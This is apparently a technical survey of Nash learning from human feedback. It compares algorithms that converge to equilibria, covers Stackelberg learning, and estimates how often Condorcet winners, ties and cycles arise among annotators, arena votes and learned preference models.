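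Algorithms differ in which game they solve and what they need to assume about the equilibria:

| Algorithm | Converges to | Condition on the original game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Penalised solution | None |
| Mirror descent with a fixed reference | Penalised solution | None |
| COMAL | Exact Nash solution | Some equilibrium gives every response that the initial policy can give |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights, 2021 result | Exact Nash solution, at a linear rate | Only one equilibrium |
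| Optimistic multiplicative weights, 2025 result | Exact Nash solution, at a linear rate | Some equilibrium gives every response |

All these guarantees apply to the final policy from training, which is the one a developer would deploy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) measures a policy's distance from equilibrium separately in the original game and the penalised game.

COMAL uses mirror descent as its inner step. Each mirror descent step reduces the KL divergence from the penalised solution by at least a fixed proportion. At τ = 0.008 and the largest step size the theorem allows, the divergence is guaranteed to halve within about 11,000 steps.

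The optimistic multiplicative weights algorithm works without a penalty. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports a 2021 convergence result for it and a later proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow in the worst case. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed the assumption of a unique equilibrium.

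The original game can meet either of the two conditions without meeting the other. With a strict Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is unique but gives every other response zero probability. With a tie between the only two responses, there are many equilibria, and some of them use both responses. The chain meets neither condition, because it has many equilibria and none of them gives *b* any probability.

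The condition that Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues call mild is very demanding for a language model, although it is weaker than the bounds that some earlier papers assumed. An equilibrium q has no negative margin against any response, and its average margin against itself is zero. If q can produce every response, its margin against each of them must therefore be zero. Every text the initial policy can produce, including gibberish, would then have to win half the time against q.

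COMAL still finds a strict Condorcet winner y* without this condition, provided it solves each round exactly. Applying the KL equation to each round, with q always giving y*, and adding up the results shows that the probability of the model giving something other than y*, summed over all rounds, is at most 2τ log(1/ρ(y*))/δ. Because this sum is bounded, the probability must shrink to zero as the rounds continue. Updating the reference therefore restores Condorcet consistency at any fixed τ.

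With several equilibria, the limit depends on whether the condition holds. If some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, all equilibria have a zero margin against every response. The last term of the KL equation then vanishes, and each round brings the policy closer to every equilibrium by the same amount. The equilibrium closest at the start remains the closest, so the process ends there, as it does with a fixed reference and a vanishing τ.

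In the chain, the two procedures end in different places. Suppose the starting model gives *a*, *b* and *c* in the ratio 1 : 1 : 99:

| Procedure | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, τ = 0.008 | 12% | 9% | 79% |
| Fixed reference, τ = 0.001 | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Fixed reference, limit as τ falls to zero | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Updated reference, τ = 0.008, after two rounds | 24% | 2% | 74% |
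| Updated reference, τ = 0.008, limit | 27% | 0% | 73% |

At first the model gives *c* so often that *b*, which beats *c*, gains probability. As *b* becomes more common, *a* does better and gains probability too. By the time *b* has disappeared, the updated model has moved past the closest equilibrium to another one.

Leal's experiments suggest that the closest equilibrium is usually a good prediction even when the reference moves. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* used 180 random games and a uniform starting policy, so the closest equilibrium was the one that spreads probability most evenly. The algorithm with a moving reference found that equilibrium in every game where it converged. In *Steering Equilibrium Selection*, Leal chose an equilibrium in advance and used it as the initial reference. Across five small games, the final policy missed the target by 0.007 on average, on a scale where the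 equilibria span between 0.33 and 1. A control experiment showed that the result depended on the reference, not on the policy from which training started.

These games suggest that developers could break ties deliberately through the reference policy. A developer who wants even coverage of tied responses could first train the reference policy to give them equally often. But the games have only a handful of options and known equilibria, so they don't show that developers could steer a language model as precisely.

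In language-model experiments, COMAL won at least 60% of comparisons against every other method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at least 56% on Qwen2.5-7B, judged by the same mixture of two reward models that supplied the training preferences. No policy can win more than half the time against an exact Nash solution, so the rival models had not reached one. But the results don't show which equilibrium COMAL approaches when there are several.

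### Stackelberg learning at a tie

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) change the order of play so that a Leader responds first and a Follower sees that response before giving another. The Leader tries to give a response that people prefer to the Follower's, and the Follower tries to improve on the Leader's. Pásztor and colleagues object that NLHF's mixed policies can be undesirable when users need consistent answers.

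Without penalties, the Follower always picks the reply that does best against the Leader's response. The Leader therefore maximises

Σ π(y) · min over y′ of P(y ≻ y′)

This is the minimax rule from voting theory, with mixtures allowed when several responses share the best score. A strict Condorcet winner scores 1/2, because its worst result is against itself, and every other response scores less. The Leader therefore always gives the Condorcet winner, whether or not other responses tie with each other.

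In the chain, the worst results are 0.50 for *a*, 0.30 for *b* and 0.45 for *c*, so the Leader always gives *a*. It would switch to *c* only if fewer than 45% of people preferred *a* to *c*. This makes it more stable than NLHF, whose probability of giving *a* drops from 100% to about 20% as *a* loses its majority over *c*. Like minimax, however, the Leader can choose a response outside the Smith set.

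When two unbeaten responses tie, the Leader is indifferent between them. Pásztor and colleagues note that, without penalties, a deterministic solution always exists but may not be unique. They also describe the Leader as indifferent in a three-way cycle with equal margins, where it may use any mixture of the three responses.

Penalties on both players also make this solution unique, provided that the reference policies give every response a nonzero probability. If the Follower's penalty goes to zero before the Leader's, the Leader keeps the starting odds between the tied responses, as NLHF does in a two-way tie. If both penalties shrink together, comparisons with other responses can also affect the odds. In the four-person colour example, red and blue are both unbeaten, but people unanimously prefer red to green and split evenly between blue and green. With uniform reference policies and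 equal small penalties, the Leader gives red about 1.5 times as often as blue. Against blue, all three replies do equally well, so the Follower can keep to its reference policy and incurs no penalty. Against red, the Follower has to avoid green, and the resulting penalty counts in the Leader's favour. This penalty is proportional to log(3/2), which produces the factor of 1.5.

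## How often ties and Condorcet winners occur

NLHF selects the strict Condorcet winner whenever one exists, apart from the effects of regularisation. When responses tie for first place, the reference policy or the training procedure determines the result. How much this matters depends on how often each case arises.

### Winners become rarer as responses multiply

Liu and colleagues study m annotators who each strictly rank n responses. In their simplest model, called impartial culture, each annotator is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the others. They also use the Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then repeats this with the remaining responses until all are ranked. When all the weights are equal, the Luce model is the same as impartial culture.

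For three or more annotators, and weights that stay within fixed limits, they prove that the chance of a strict Condorcet winner falls roughly as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of annotators, rounded up. With three annotators the chance falls as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times rarer. With five it falls as n^(−2/3), and with any even number it falls as 1/n. Sauermann had proved the rate for odd panels under impartial culture in 2022.

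A rough argument explains the exponent. A response y is the strict winner only if no rival ranks above it for l = ⌈m/2⌉ or more annotators. If y is in the top fraction u of every annotator's ranking, the probability that a given rival ranks above it for l particular annotators is at most about u^l. With n rivals, y is likely to win only if n·u^l is about 1 or less, so u has to be about n^(−1/l) or less. The chance that y ranks that high with all m annotators is about n^(−m/l). Since any of the n responses could do so, the chance that there is a strict winner is about n^(1−m/l).

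For small panels, the probability of a strict Condorcet winner declines slowly as the number of responses grows. Under impartial culture, three annotators produce a strict winner 94% of the time with three responses, about 32% with 64 and about 9% with 1,000.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses n grows, with the probability of no cycle shrinking at least exponentially. But the responses in a cycle can all lose to a Condorcet winner, so this result alone doesn't imply that NLHF will vary its answers. Cycles are uncommon with only three responses, occurring in about 6% of draws when Liu and colleagues assigned random shares to the six possible rankings.

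### What ties contribute

Both theorems cover even numbers of annotators, so they already account for ties. The effect of ties is clearest with two annotators, a case the theorems leave out. One response beats another only if both annotators prefer it, so a strict winner exists only if they share a favourite, which happens with probability 1/n. A weak winner always exists, because each annotator's favourite gets at least one of the two votes against any other response. Cycles never occur, because both annotators would need to have cyclic preferences.

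With 64 responses, two random rankings produce a strict winner 1.6% of the time and leave an average of 4.7 responses unbeaten. NLHF permits any mixture of the unbeaten responses.

Adding annotators one at a time makes the chance of a strict winner jump up and down. These are the probabilities for three responses and random rankings:

| Annotators | Strict winner | Weak winners only | No unbeaten response |
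|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 4 | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| 5 | 93% | 0% | 7% |

Four annotators can't produce a three-way cycle. A cycle needs three majorities of at least three votes each, or nine votes in total. A single ranking can agree with only two of the three majorities, so four rankings supply at most eight votes.

With more responses, a panel with an even number of annotators can leave every response beaten. The rough argument above still applies, but an unbeaten response now has to avoid rivals that m/2 + 1 annotators rank above it. For four annotators, this suggests that the chance of a weak winner falls only as n^(−1/3), while the chance of a strict one falls as 1/n. Both chances approach zero, but over a wide range of n, an unbeaten response often exists while a strict winner rarely does.

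For a single pair, the chance that m annotators from an evenly split population tie exactly is the number of ways to choose half of them, divided by 2^m. Lopsided populations produce ties too:

| Annotators | Population split 50–50 | 60–40 | 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 34.6% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| 16 | 19.6% | 14.2% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 1.0% | Almost never |

If a population favours one response by 60 to 40, a panel of ten annotators drawn from it will tie about one time in five. Most such ties occur because the panel is small, and a larger one would show the majority.

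A tie prevents a strict winner only if it involves an otherwise unbeaten response, but such ties are common at the panel sizes researchers use. With four responses and random rankings, 17 annotators produce a strict winner about five times in six, but 16 do so only slightly more than half the time. Most of the cases where 16 annotators produce no strict winner are ties for first place. Any loss among 16 annotators is by at least two votes, so if every response loses to some other, adding a seventeenth annotator can't create a strict winner. So 16 annotators produce no weak winner at most about one time in six, and they produce a weak winner but no strict one at least 30% of the time.

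### Why real responses may behave differently

Impartial culture is an extreme assumption because it makes all rankings equally common, which splits the population evenly on every pair. The no-tie assumption then fails for every pair in the population, even if a panel with an odd number of members always has a majority on each pair.

Under the Luce model with unequal weights, by contrast, the share of people who prefer y to y′ is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. A response with a larger weight than every other is therefore the population's Condorcet winner, however many responses there are. The theorem shows that a panel of fixed size will usually miss this winner when n is large enough, not that the population lacks one. Liu and colleagues conclude that NLHF will almost always mix its answers, but this follows only if the game uses the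 panel's own votes. If a preference model learned the population's shares accurately, NLHF would choose the highest-weight response every time.

For any fixed limits on the weights, a large enough n outweighs any advantage that one response has, but real samples may never get that large. For example, suppose 99% of people prefer a correct answer to each of 63 wrong ones. A given wrong answer gets at least two of three annotators' votes against the correct one with probability 0.0003, so the correct answer beats all 63 at least 98% of the time.

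Liu and colleagues do relax the assumption that everyone follows the model. With five annotators, for example, the chance of a Condorcet winner still falls to zero even if one annotator's ranking is arbitrary, provided it is independent of the other four. This result allows for eccentric annotators, but it doesn't cover questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

### A learned preference model

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sampled sets of 64 responses from a Llama 3 model and filled in each set's preference matrix with a learned preference model. In 73.8% of the sets, the response with the highest Borda score was also the strict Condorcet winner.

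Borda and Condorcet select the same response in 73.8% of samples. A Condorcet winner can also exist without having the highest Borda score, so winners exist in at least 73.8% of samples, more than twice the 32% that three random rankings would give. On this kind of data, the choice between the two standards can therefore matter in at most about a quarter of samples.

Hosseini and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing a response from each sample without further training: picking the Borda winner and drawing from the equilibrium. A language model judged the chosen responses against reference answers:

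| Dataset | Borda winner | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 45.7% | 48.8% |

The equilibrium was ahead each time, but with 100 prompts per dataset, gaps of one to three points could be chance.

The 73.8% figure has little bearing on ties, because a learned preference model almost never outputs exactly 1/2. If people were evenly split between the two best responses, the model would still give one a narrow majority, and the sample would count as having a strict winner. Hosseini and colleagues also queried each pair in only one order and set the reverse to one minus the answer, so any position bias in the model is recorded in the matrix as a preference. A single network trained on many people's choices may also be more consistent than the people are.

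Their lower bound on error gives a sense of how much harm a false majority does. Suppose the model estimates that y₁ beats every other response by 52 to 48, and that the others all tie. The truth could be that y₁ beats y₂ by even more, or that y₂ beats y₁ by 52 to 48. A policy that always gives y₁ would lose to y₂ by 52 to 48 in the second case. The safest policy gives y₁ half the time and a third response the other half, and in either case some response beats this policy by 51 to 49. No method that uses only the model's estimates can guarantee better. A near-tie can therefore change which response the trained model gives while changing its win rate by only a point or two.

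### "Tie" votes in public arenas

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,795,852 human votes cast on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose "tie" in 18.7% of votes and "both are bad" in 17.0%, so more than a third of votes named no winner. Lee's lower figure of 11.4% was a median across pairs of models, not a share of all votes.

In the voting model that Chen and colleagues use, a person votes "both are bad" when neither answer reaches an acceptable standard, even if one is clearly better. That standard also changed over time. For the same two unchanged language models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties showed no trend. If a developer counted both kinds of vote as "no preference", indifference would therefore seem to grow when only people's expectations had changed.

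Tang and colleagues found that draws made up about 30–40% of votes in three arena datasets: 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on search agents and 30,000 on models that read images. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the text prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They were about as likely when the two models' overall ratings were close as when they were far apart. These results suggest that many draws come from questions that both models answer correctly, where it doesn't matter much which answer NLHF selects.

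These rates measure how often individuals are indifferent, not how often a majority vote would tie. On Chatbot Arena, usually only one person compares a given pair of answers, which respond to that person's own prompt, so the data can't show whether a population would split evenly over them.

Judgements by language models have a similar limit. Hosseini and colleagues required their judge to name a winner and recorded a draw whenever it changed its answer after they swapped the order of the responses. In one comparison on HelpSteer2 prompts, between 38% and 55% of results were draws, depending on the method. Those draws measure the judge's sensitivity to order, not how many people would consider the responses equal.

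### Winners and cycles among whole models

Khalaf and colleagues pooled recent votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and found that the bipartisan set contained only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was therefore the strict Condorcet winner in the pooled data.

The majorities behind such a result can depend heavily on who votes. Khalaf and colleagues grouped the votes by the language of the prompt and checked how often two randomly drawn groups disagreed about which of two models was better. For the five most disputed pairs, the groups disagreed 42–47% of the time. For pairs like these, a slightly different mix of languages could produce a tie or reverse the majority. These comparisons also average over thousands of prompts, so a model can beat every rival overall even when the responses to many individual prompts form ties or cycles.

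The highest count of cycles comes from data without human judges. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and treats measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters. Each measurement counts as a vote for the model that does better on it, or as an abstention when two models are nearly level. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects.

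The total is much less alarming than it sounds, because the search covered every set of three measurements from a list of six and every set of three models with complete data, and one cycle anywhere was enough to count a subject as cyclic. The total doesn't show what share of comparisons are cyclic, or whether a Condorcet winner ranks above the models in the cycle. Accuracy and speed also conflict more systematically than two people's opinions of an answer usually do. The result does show that cycles are easy to find when criteria conflict, as they could for annotators who care about different things.

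### The missing count

CoVal is better suited to the question because an average of about 17 people rank the same four responses to each prompt. Anyone with the data could count how many of its 1,399 sets of rankings have a strict Condorcet winner, only weak winners, or no unbeaten response. Comparing the counts for odd and even numbers of annotators would show how many ties come from panel size.

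Holliday and colleagues counted the sets in which one annotator can change the outcome, but those counts do not show how often ties occur. With 16 annotators, one person who switches sides on a tied pair changes the margin by 0.125, which at τ = 0.01 multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 500. If the reference policy already favours one of them by a factor of ten billion, the trained model barely changes, and the tie does not appear in the count. Knowing that 1,320 of the sets meet the condition for DPO to have a solution does not help either, because sets with ties, cycles or clear winners can all meet it.

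A count on CoVal would describe only its panels, but the question about NLHF concerns the population whose preferences the model learns. Answering it would take a larger study of fewer prompts. Researchers could sample eight responses to each prompt from the model they intend to train, and recruit people who resemble its users. Each person would compare pairs in random order, with "no preference" as an option. By Lee's rule of thumb, detecting a 55–45 majority with 90% probability takes about 1,050 decisive votes, so testing all 28 pairs would take nearly 30,000 per prompt. If a short first round identified the likely winner, only the seven comparisons between it and the other responses would need the full number, or about 7,400 votes in addition to the first round.

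No sample can prove that a population is exactly tied, so the researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a tie, such as any majority smaller than 55%. They could then report how often one response clearly beats all seven rivals, how often the leading response is effectively tied with a rival, and how often every response clearly loses to another. To complete the test, they could run a learned preference model on the same pairs and check how often it predicts a clear majority where people were nearly tied, and whether its clear winners match the ones people chose.
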